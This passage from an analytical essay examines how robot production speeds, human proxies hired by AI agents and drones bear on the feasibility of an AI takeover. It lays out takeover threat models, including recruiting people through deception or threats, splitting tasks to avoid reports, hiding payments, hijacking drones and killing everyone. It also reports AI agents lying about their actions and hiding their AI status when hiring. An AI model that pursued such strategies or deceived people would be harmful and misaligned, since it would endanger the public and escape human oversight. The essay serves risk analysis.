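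A fleet that worked without people would also have to repair itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects robots to advance very quickly under superintelligent control, accepts in his interview with Rodriguez that people may stay ahead of them in some respects. He compares robots to aeroplanes, which still can't repair themselves as birds do. The robot maker AgiBot told Global Times that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

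Even good robots would fail regularly. GEN-1 reached a 99% success rate on several simple tasks. If 1,000 robots each attempted one task a minute at that rate, ten attempts would fail every minute. If other robots could fix 99% of these failures, a person would still have to step in every ten minutes. Recovering from failures therefore matters as much for unsupervised work as avoiding them. Recovery is also harder to train for, because a jammed or broken machine can be in many different states.

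### How many robots exist

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each type the world produced in 2025, and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
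| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

They distrust the figure for humanoids, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want the machines for research or publicity. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, since companies buy them for inspection and security work.

Humanoid production has continued to grow quickly in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 4 December 2026). In August the firm had projected more than 50,000 for the whole year (Counterpoint Research, *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*). That would be about three times the 2025 total, a doubling time of roughly seven months. China's industry ministry expects China alone to make twice that number.

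Other counts differ widely, even for the same six months. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives a figure from the research firm IDC. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two more, one each from the firm Smart Analytics Global and a Chinese industry alliance.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 |
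|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | more than 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | more than 30,000 |

Counts of humanoid robots differ partly because companies don't sell every robot they make. According to an article published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), Morgan Stanley's forecasts cover only sales to outside customers and leave out prototypes, trials before an order and robots that companies use themselves. Robots that collect training data in their maker's own centre could therefore appear in one count and not in another. For 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counted installations, while Fortune (2026) reports that the firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipments.

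China's share also depends on the definition. Koetsier puts it at 95%, well above the figure in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), although both cite IDC. The 95% figure probably counts robots from Chinese makers, while the 77.9% figure probably counts robots sold within China.

Few of these humanoids do manual work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection and research, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Based on Counterpoint's total, about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses worldwide.

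### Factories, gears and wartime precedents

Denain and Rivière also asked how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers would run the expansion, and mostly set aside robots building robots. As precedents, they used cases where a war made demand for a product jump. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after demand jumped.

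| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

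Denain and Rivière use an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the fastest and slowest cases. Output of four-legged robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by the acceleration factor gives growth of 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to seven months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, they get a doubling every 10 to 16 months.

Growth of that kind can't begin until new factories open. A factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, or six to nine at best. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, though converting a car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

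The scarcest component is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that lowers the motor's speed and increases its turning force. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any.

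In the third quarter of 2026, humanoid makers were shipping robots at a rate of about 64,000 a year. Three more doublings would take them to the limit set by present production of reducer gears. At one doubling every six months, they would reach it in early 2028. Dexterous hands could make that happen sooner. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 motorised joints per hand, and Denain and Rivière think widespread use of such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. If each robot needed three times as many reducers of every type, present production would support only about 170,000 humanoids a year.

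Gear makers can expand because their work doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip-making. Denain and Rivière think a fourfold increase by 2030 is a reasonable minimum, and a 10-fold to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surged. Other parts would then become scarce. Current output of the third kind of reducer is enough for a million humanoids a year, and current output of torque sensors is enough for 1.25 million.

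In their main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027 and companies spend much of 2028 building capacity. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Wartime growth rates alone would give 10 to 30 million, but delays in building factories and expanding gear production lower the estimate. Drones can be made in less specialised factories and could reach 100 to 200 million a year.

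Market forecasts are lower because they don't assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. IDC (2026) expects shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030.

### Forethought's doubling times

Forethought instead assumes that AI can supply unlimited cheap thinking and control robots as well as people control their own bodies. It then uses two methods to estimate how long the stock of robots and other machines would take to double with today's physical technology.

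The first compares the output of factories with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the research note says billions, but the ratio is the same). If all the new value became more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years. Forethought thinks that better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four. Complex factories take more than a year to build and human labour makes up roughly half the cost, but working day and night would offset at least part of that. Its final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

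The second calculates how soon a humanoid could pay for its own construction:

1. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, which makes its labour worth $240,000 a year.
3. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.
4. That price assumes existing factories, whose cost their owners spread over perhaps ten years. To double in one year, the robots would have to pay for new factories in one year, making that part of the price ten times higher. Rushing construction costs more too, so the doubling time rises to one or two years.
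5. Replacing expensive human engineers with AI might halve the cost of a robot, which brings the doubling time back to about a year.

Both methods rely on a guess about how much AI would improve productivity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Forethought puts less weight on the second method. The appendix concludes that the initial doubling time is likely "on the order of a few years", longer than the headline estimate. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

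Forethought expects growth to speed up afterwards, because robots become cheaper as factories gain experience. It estimates that the stock of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. For instance, if the first three doublings took a year each, the next three might take six months each.

### Binder's input-output model

Forethought's first method counts a dollar's worth of breakfast cereal the same as a dollar's worth of machine tools, even though cereal can't become part of a new factory. Binder avoids this problem in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts, by using input-output tables, which are US government records of what each industry buys from every other industry. Binder combines these with data on the equipment each industry owns.

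Let *x* be a list of each industry's yearly output. If the economy reinvests everything, output has three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

*Ax* is the material industries use up, *Dx* is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and *gBx* is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at the rate *g*. A computer searches for the mix of industries that gives the highest *g*.

For example, suppose an economy has a single industry, in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and 6 cents of replacement parts, and requires 90 cents of equipment. The remaining 54 cents can buy new equipment, so the stock of equipment grows by 0.54 ÷ 0.90, or 60% a year. With continuous reinvestment, it doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2 years.

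Binder's calculation for 398 industries starts with free labour and then adds costs one at a time. The table shows doubling times in years, calculated from his growth rates, for factories that keep their present hours and for those that run day and night.

| Costs included | Present hours | Day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing in place of workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
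| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in building and installing equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output for people to consume | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Faster wear from constant use lowers growth by only about 2.5 percentage points a year. The price of replacing workers matters more. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000, far less than most humanoids do now. He writes in AI Frontiers that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his table that increase raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at present hours.

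The calculation describes an economy that already has the right industries. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output today and would make up 17.1% in the fastest-growing mix. The second post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to that mix without letting people's consumption fall below its present level. It uses electricity as the best single measure of the whole economy, because every industry needs it and power stations are slow to build. If factories run day and night, half of output goes into investment, and construction takes half a year, electricity output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year.

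Binder considers his assumptions conservative because they exclude new technology. The third post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months with production methods better suited to robots. But the model assumes that from the first day AI can do every job and companies know which machines to build, so it can't show how long it would take to reach that point.

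### A robot economy in months

Kokotajlo's timeline is even shorter. According to Rodriguez's summary, he expects superintelligent systems to invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months. They would buy car factories and convert them to build robots, at first using human workers directed by AI. He also argues that a fully automated economy could eventually double in size every few weeks, because grass can already grow at that rate.

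Based on published factory times, production could start quickly but could not create a large economy within a year. If car plants took eight months to convert, they could produce robots for four months of the first year. At the present limit of 500,000 humanoids a year, they would make about 170,000. A tenfold increase in gear production would allow 1.7 million, but Denain and Rivière expect such an increase to take about three years. The US needed four years to build its synthetic rubber industry, even with government money and wartime urgency.

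A superintelligent system might do better than those precedents. It could design robots that need fewer precision gears, or rely on wheeled machines and drones, which factories already make by the million. Denain and Rivière don't model that possibility. But according to Binder, some specialised equipment takes more than a year to deliver, and a superintelligent system would have to shorten those waits too. The example of grass shows that very fast doubling is physically possible, but it doesn't show that the first robot factories could achieve it.

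Kokotajlo thinks producing robots is a bigger bottleneck than controlling them. He thinks learning to operate them would be "incredibly fast", because superintelligent systems would by definition learn from as little data as people do.

### Data or hardware

The estimates disagree largely because they assume different managers.

| Source | Who runs production | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | people | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, perhaps 5 to 10 million |
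| Forethought | abundant AI labour | robots first double in about a year |
| Binder | abundant AI labour, with today's production methods | output doubles in one to two years, after a build-out of about four |
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez | superintelligent AI, at first directing people | a robot economy in months |

If ten million hours of recordings and simple grippers are enough, scaling up robot production seems likely to take longer than preparing the data, assuming human managers and current learning methods. Ten thousand workers wearing cameras could record that much in 143 working days, and cleaning the recordings and filling gaps might take another year or two. Raising production to a few million humanoids a year would take about three years.

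But those three years begin only when robots become useful enough to create the demand. Mass production therefore largely follows data collection, so a year's delay in training robots delays the millions of robots by about a year. Companies that build factories in advance shorten the total time.

Data would be the slower constraint if robots needed much more of it, or a kind that cameras can't record. Recording Goldberg's 876 million hours in a year would require nearly 1.5 million robots, which would take three years to build at the present gear limit. If Brooks is right that dexterity depends on touch, developers would first have to invent ways to record touch. His forecast of more than ten years is longer than any of the production estimates.

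With abundant AI labour, hardware is the slower step in all three estimates, but only because each assumes that AI can already control the robots. None of them is evidence that the data would be easy to get. If AI systems could manage factories very well but still needed ten million hours of recordings, the two steps would take about equally long at first. Filming would take five to seven months, and converting car plants at the same time would take six to ten. Hardware would then lag as gear makers tried to keep up. How much that would delay a takeover depends on how many robots the takeover would need.

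## People acting on an AI's behalf

An AI system without capable robots could use human proxies, people who do physical work on its behalf. People already have hands, a sense of touch and years of experience in the physical world, so the AI would need no robot interaction data for any task they were able and willing to do.

### How a person replaces robot skill

Suppose a cooling fan fails in a data centre. An AI system detects the temperature rise, works out which fan has stopped and orders a new one. A technician does everything that would be hard for a robot, finding the machine, removing the old fan and fitting the replacement, and then sends a photograph. The AI compares the photograph with the manual and checks that the temperature is falling.

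Checking a worker's result is easy when a sensor reports it directly, as the thermometer does here, but a photograph shows only what the worker chose to include. In March 2026 an AI agent named Lobsty Klawfman hired a man in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea. Wilkins writes in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a…* that the agent could not see photographs or video, so its human operators told it that the footage left out the moment of release. The agent then scolded the man on social media. It announced that it had paid him $270, but he complained that the money had not arrived. Many newer models can interpret images, but a worker could still fake a photograph.

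### Reasons to help

People might work for an AI for several reasons, which affect how easily it could lose their help.

| Person | Reason for helping | What could end the help |
|---|---|---|
| Paid worker | a wage or fee | missed payment, a better offer, doubts about the task |
| Deceived worker | a false account of the employer or the purpose | discovering the truth |
| Coerced person | a threat, such as exposing a secret | going to the police |
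| Willing supporter | belief in the AI's aims, or hope of sharing its power | a change of mind |
| Employee of an organisation that an AI runs | an ordinary job | a strike, or orders from owners, courts or regulators |

The same person can fit several of these descriptions. Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* describes an AI shop manager that recruited paid staff but did not tell applicants it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them.

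Ordinary employees have the least reason to become suspicious. A power station's staff would keep replacing worn valves if an AI took over scheduling and purchasing, because their work would not change.

### A marketplace for AI agents

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. An agent can search profiles by location, skill and hourly rate, or post a task that people can apply to do. The site holds the payment until the agent accepts proof of the work, such as a photograph. Heise's *Rent a human* points out that people post tasks there too.

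Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 task postings publicly visible on 20 February. The site gives each poster an identifier that depends on how they connect, so the researchers could separate postings made on the web page from those made through programmatic channels, which are intended for software. Of the 303 postings, 204 came from the web page and 99 (32.7%) from programmatic channels.

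That share doesn't measure how many employers were AI systems, because a person can post through a programmatic channel and an AI agent can use a web browser. The timing does suggest automation. The typical gap between postings was four minutes for the programmatic channel and 34 minutes for the web page. One account, which sometimes used the name Claude, posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds. But a person could have written the tasks and let software submit them.

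Some postings look as if nobody checked them. They gave workers a localhost address for submitting results. That address always refers to the computer in use, so the results would never have left the worker's own machine.

Few tasks needed physical work. People could do 91.7% of the tasks remotely. The paper counts 14 that required someone to be in a particular place, although the remaining 8.3% would be 25. One of these was to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 7:30 p.m. with a cold drink. The median payment was $25 per worker.

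Two researchers independently judged which postings were abusive. The largest of their six categories involved gathering information about places or people, and the others included fraud, impersonation and fake activity on social media. The categories contain about 35 abusive postings in all, but elsewhere the paper gives the total as 51. Seven simple screening rules caught all 51 with one false alarm. Because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same postings, the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Abuse is also common where people do the hiring. Earlier research they cite found it in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com.

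### Many profiles and little completed work

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that by March it had more than 590,000 registered workers and about 11,300 open tasks. Co-founder Patricia Tani said that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs, or about one for every 107 people registered. In December, RentAHuman's home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles but did not give the number of completed jobs.

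The February postings suggest even less activity. They offered 12,049 places for workers, and people had filled between 0.8% and 2.4% of them, depending on which of the paper's totals is correct. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 had no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters took the work without paying. One of the two followed an Instagram page as a task required, sent a screenshot and got no reply. But posters may also have closed tasks they no longer wanted.

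WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing, even though he asked for only $5 an hour. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He took another job putting up flyers, but they were not ready when he arrived. Every task he tried was advertising for an AI startup.

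RentAHuman had $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, according to the founder's profile on its Y Combinator page. Most of that could have come from workers, since 2,000 people paying $9.99 a month for a verified account would bring in about $20,000.

Many people on the site are willing to take instructions from an unknown employer that may be a machine. The typical posting drew 29 applications. So far, AI agents have had little useful work to offer them.

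### AI managers

AI agents that run businesses give further examples of what directing people involves. In 2025 Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its office. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. Claudius agreed when an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers received a staff discount, but it did not reliably learn from such mistakes.

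Andon Labs, a startup that studies AI safety by giving agents real businesses, went further in San Francisco by signing a three-year lease on a shop and giving an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, hired staff and watched the shop through security cameras. By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

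That month Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs also legally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay.

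The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of an error. The source is an AI-written summary in an incident database, so it is weaker evidence than the account of the dismissal.

Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona also advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026).

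Mona was much worse at running the café day to day. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and sometimes ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. It also bought 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. The baristas were supplying judgement about the physical world as well as labour.

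The café has not paid for itself either. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that it had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink since mid-April, but had less than $5,000 left of its budget of more than $21,000, much of which had been spent on setting up. By November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the cost of running the AI often matched or exceeded the day's takings.

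These agents can therefore recruit people and spend money, but they have not shown that they can earn enough from a shop to pay a workforce. Luna's budget would cover two or three American manual workers for a year at $40,000 each. A hundred workers would cost $4 million a year. An AI could perhaps earn that through computer work, which it does much better than running a shop.

### A tenfold increase in output

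Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to be the first stage of an industrial explosion, before robots can replace the workers. People might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI watch them work and give advice. Other AI systems would improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates how much physical output could grow from three factors:

- More productive workers would double it.
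- Better-run organisations would triple it.
- More manual workers, as AI replaced people in office jobs, would double it again.

Multiplied together, 2 × 3 × 2 makes 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

The factor of two for more productive workers comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. An AI's advice would have to make an average worker as good as the best to reach it. Some of the difference comes from knowing what to do next, which an AI could tell anyone. Practice, strength and care also matter, and on an assembly line the speed of the machines may set the pace for everyone.

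The factor of three comes from the finding that the top firms are about three times as productive as the average. Better planning could spread some of their methods, but leading firms may also have better equipment and products, which advice alone cannot provide. They may also employ better workers, so multiplying this factor by the first probably counts some of the same advantage twice. Mona and Luna are evidence that today's AI managers do worse than competent people, although Forethought is considering far more capable systems.

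Doubling the number of manual workers would not necessarily double output, because the newcomers would need tools, machines and space. In a common economic model where labour accounts for half the cost of production, output grows with the square root of the number of workers if the equipment stays the same. Twice as many workers would then produce 1.41 times as much. Night shifts could raise output by more than this by using machines that are now idle. The newcomers would also be beginners, which conflicts with the assumption that everyone works as well as the best workers.

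If each factor delivered half its expected gain, output would be 4.5 times as high (1.5 × 2 × 1.5). Forethought points out that AI might also lead people to do better than today's best workers, which would raise the figure.

A 4.5-fold increase equals more than two doublings, and a tenfold increase equals more than three. If the stock of robots took about a year to double at first, as Forethought estimates, better-directed people might add more to production in the early years than robots would, and a shortage of robot data would not prevent this.

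### Refusals, reports and records

Unlike robots, people may notice what they are helping with and refuse or report it. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 1,000, that chance is about 90% with 100 people, about 37% with 1,000, and less than 1% with 5,000.

An AI could divide the work so that nobody understood the whole. One person might collect a parcel, another assemble a frame and a third deliver it. Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers on RentAHuman see only their own instructions. The site also labelled 300 of the 303 postings as coming from a human, including every one made through a programmatic channel. A request to confirm a library's opening hours looks harmless whatever the poster's purpose.

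Dividing the work also brings in more people who could report it. Splitting a project among ten times as many workers lowers the risk of a report only if each worker becomes less than a tenth as likely to make one. The parts still have to fit together, and somebody has to receive, store and assemble them. Workers in the same building will also talk to each other.

Large-scale secrecy is possible with enough authority. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped enrich uranium for the atomic bomb, and most did not know what they were making, although Soviet spies learned about the wider project. The US government could fence off the site, check people's backgrounds and appeal to their patriotism. An AI that already ran a government or a large company might have similar advantages, but one posting tasks on a website would not.

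People also can't be counted on to refuse. Several openly dubious tasks on RentAHuman attracted dozens of applicants, and Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign that the site removed such postings at the time. A person might refuse to do something obviously violent, yet accept $25 for a small task that contributes to it. Reporting a suspicious task helps only if someone believes the report and has the power to act on it.

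Investigators can also trace payments. Banks, card companies and marketplaces keep records that can connect workers who have never met. Cryptocurrency hides names better, although many of its payment systems leave a public list of transactions. Employment law could add to the records. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) argues that the more exactly software dictates a job, the stronger the case for treating the worker as an employee. A company would then normally have to act as the employer and take responsibility for what happened. Courts still disagree about whether even Uber drivers are employees.

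People acting for an AI may also lack the manual skill a task requires. An AI can tell a beginner which bolt to loosen and see from a photograph that the wrong panel is open, but it can't feel that the thread is about to strip, and the beginner may not recognise the feeling. Written instructions also omit much that an experienced mechanic does by habit. The baristas and shop assistants at Andon Labs' businesses did fairly simple work, which provides little evidence about how well a novice could do skilled work with an AI's guidance.

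An AI could hire someone who already has the skill, but that costs more, and experienced workers are more likely to recognise what they are making. A machinist with 20 years' experience can often guess what an unusual part is for, while a courier may have no idea what is in a box.

### Which physical needs remain

An AI might not need robot data for much of the work it would want done early on, because people could do that work. People already run power stations, replace computer parts, drive lorries and build factories. If an AI gained control of the organisations they work for, it would not have to train robots for those jobs as long as the staff kept coming to work.

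People could also help end the shortage. Becher reports that some work on RentAHuman involves recording detailed hand movements. At the Chinese wage of about $12 per usable hour, an AI with $1 million could pay for about 83,000 hours of recordings. The phones that Forethought imagines workers wearing would also film their work, and that footage could be used for training without a separate collection campaign.

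Proxies are least useful for work that people would refuse to do once they understood it, such as using force against others or stopping colleagues from shutting down a data centre. An AI might find a few willing supporters, but it could not assume that enough of them would have the right skills and be in the right places. If most people turned against it, the AI would also need another source of labour, and the number of workers needed would depend on how many AIs they had to maintain.

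An AI that relies on people for physical work still lacks unsupervised physical capability, because those people could stop working. This protects them only if they learn in time that they have a reason to stop, and by then some of them may have spent years building and training the robots that could replace them.

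## How much physical capability a takeover requires

An AI could take control of the world while still relying on human workers. A shortage of robot data would slow a takeover only if the takeover needed skilled robots, and some kinds of takeover need them much less than others.

### Four levels of capability

The table separates four levels of physical capability according to what robots would have to learn.

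| Capability | Example | Robot data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting society through computers | shutting down payment systems or a power grid | none |
| Using force through existing machines | flying armed drones | navigation and target recognition, with almost no handling of objects |
| Governing people who keep working | running a state whose citizens still staff its power stations | none, as long as people do the physical work |
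| Surviving without people | mining, making chips and repairing machinery with robots alone | varied manual skill, including repair |

Disruption alone would not be a takeover, which requires lasting control. People could repair the damage and disconnect the computers responsible, and a long blackout would cut power to the AI's data centres. But an AI that governed people against their will would have taken over even if they still did every manual job. It would need some way to make them obey, such as force or control of the institutions they already obey.

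Only survival without people depends heavily on the data that is scarce.

### Drones and other existing machines

According to Denain and Rivière, the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, or 1,000 for every humanoid robot. After Russia invaded Ukraine, production of small piloted drones, which started in workshops rather than traditional factories, grew to more than two million a year.

Flying a drone to a target takes much less skill than using a robot hand. The drone touches nothing on the way, and engineers can describe its flight with well-understood equations, so simulation works well. In *MonoRace* (2026), drone controllers trained in a simulator with randomly varied settings beat human racers, and their real times closely matched the simulated ones. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its policy, without any further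 training on real drones, flew a best lap of 5.10 seconds, compared with 5.19 for a champion-level pilot. But that policy relied on 42 cameras around an indoor arena to track the drone, and no battlefield would have such a camera system.

Recognising targets requires real recordings, and the war in Ukraine supplies them in large amounts. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). That equals BrainCo's estimate of all the high-quality robot data in the world in early 2026. According to the UK government, a Ukrainian database draws on thousands of cameras and infrared sensors that have recorded millions of objects such as tanks and drones.

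Some weapons already work largely by themselves. Ukraine's Ministry of Defense reported in June 2026 that new interceptor drones were destroying Shahed-type attack drones autonomously (*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). One developer's technology can automate 95% of the interception. But pilots still fly most of the war's drones, and Ukraine's principle is to keep a person involved in combat decisions, according to Hunder (2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*).

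A hostile AI would first have to gain control of such machines. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. It describes an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which hijacked drones and driverless vehicles deliver explosives, but it doesn't explain who would load the explosives. Loading them would take either human helpers or robots with capable hands.

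People also have to charge, arm and launch drones. If they stopped, an AI with a million drones ready to fly would run out in 100 days at 10,000 launches a day. An AI that won by force would still need workers for jobs drones can't do, such as operating power stations.

### Taking control without bodies

Holden Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes essay that AI systems could do without bodies at first. He imagines an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces.

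These copies could earn money and recruit people through deception, threats or promises of better treatment under AI rule. Their human allies could buy property and servers in their own names, giving the AI systems a base that authorities would struggle to identify. The base would only have to become strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

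None of this requires robot interaction data, but several steps are harder than they sound:

- **Research.** Many discoveries depend on better instruments and measurements as well as on more researchers.
- **New weapons.** The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. Better designers would shorten that time, but factories and test flights would still be necessary.
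- **Loyalty.** Political and military leaders have usually won followers partly through personal presence. An AI that used a human figurehead would depend on that person.
- **Money and territory.** Banks can freeze accounts, and other countries can blockade a territory that an AI openly controls.

These difficulties matter most if AI systems have to build their power from nothing, and much less if governments have already put AI in charge of armed forces and public administration. The weapons would then already exist, and staff would be used to following the AI's instructions. Karnofsky expects something like this by default, with AI systems spread throughout the economy and possibly operating military drones and aircraft. In that case, the main physical obstacle is gaining control of machines that people have already built.

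### Killing everyone

An AI that wanted to rule a world without people would need far more physical capability. Alexey Turchin argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI without robots could enslave people, or kill everyone and perish with them. To outlive them, it would need robots that could maintain its infrastructure without human help.

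Turchin describes how a takeover might happen without exotic technology. In his scenario, an AI takes over one country through a human puppet, builds a robot workforce there and then attacks everyone else. Humanoid robots would mainly operate machinery designed for people, not fight. Although the workforce would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, he guesses that building it might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty.

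A year looks much too short, because in Binder's model an economy with abundant AI labour takes more than four years to double its electricity output for the first time. Turchin accepts that other countries might notice such a project and attack it before it was finished. Microscopic self-replicating machines would be easier to hide and would need no robot data, but nobody has built them.

Killing everyone would also be difficult in itself. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would need four things:

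- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people

The last of these matters because some people would survive the first attack. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and an AI would have to act against them after the society that maintained its computers had collapsed.

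AI Impacts, a research group, calls killing everyone "suicide" for an AI that still depends on people. Power stations need replacement parts, and the graphics processors that run AI systems last about five to seven years. An AI could last longer by running fewer copies of itself and keeping spare processors, but it would still need electricity and some way to install the spares.

### What self-sufficiency involves

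Ajeya Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely if every human died (*Self-sufficient AI*, 2026). Such a population would have to keep its existing machines running, mine quartz, refine it into silicon, make chips, and build data centres and power stations.

The definition of self-sufficiency covers physical infrastructure as well as the AI's abilities. An AI that could run a power station with robots would not be self-sufficient if people still ran all the power stations. Cotra notes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might take over the world while still depending on people for important physical work. AI systems would therefore need to be self-sufficient to survive human extinction, but not necessarily to take over.

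A later post in Planned Obsolescence divides the automation of an industry into three milestones, based on what would happen if either the people or the machines disappeared:

- **Adequacy:** machines can keep producing something without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left.

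Suppose an industry produces 100 units a year. If it would produce 5 without people, it has reached adequacy. If it would produce 40 without people and 20 without machines, it has passed parity. At supremacy, it would produce more than 100 without people. Cotra's remark that a takeover would be "trivial" is about a world where AI has reached supremacy in making chips, power and everything else it runs on. Barely self-sufficient AI would be at adequacy, where it might survive without people but would produce far less.

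### Hands, repairs and the last 1%

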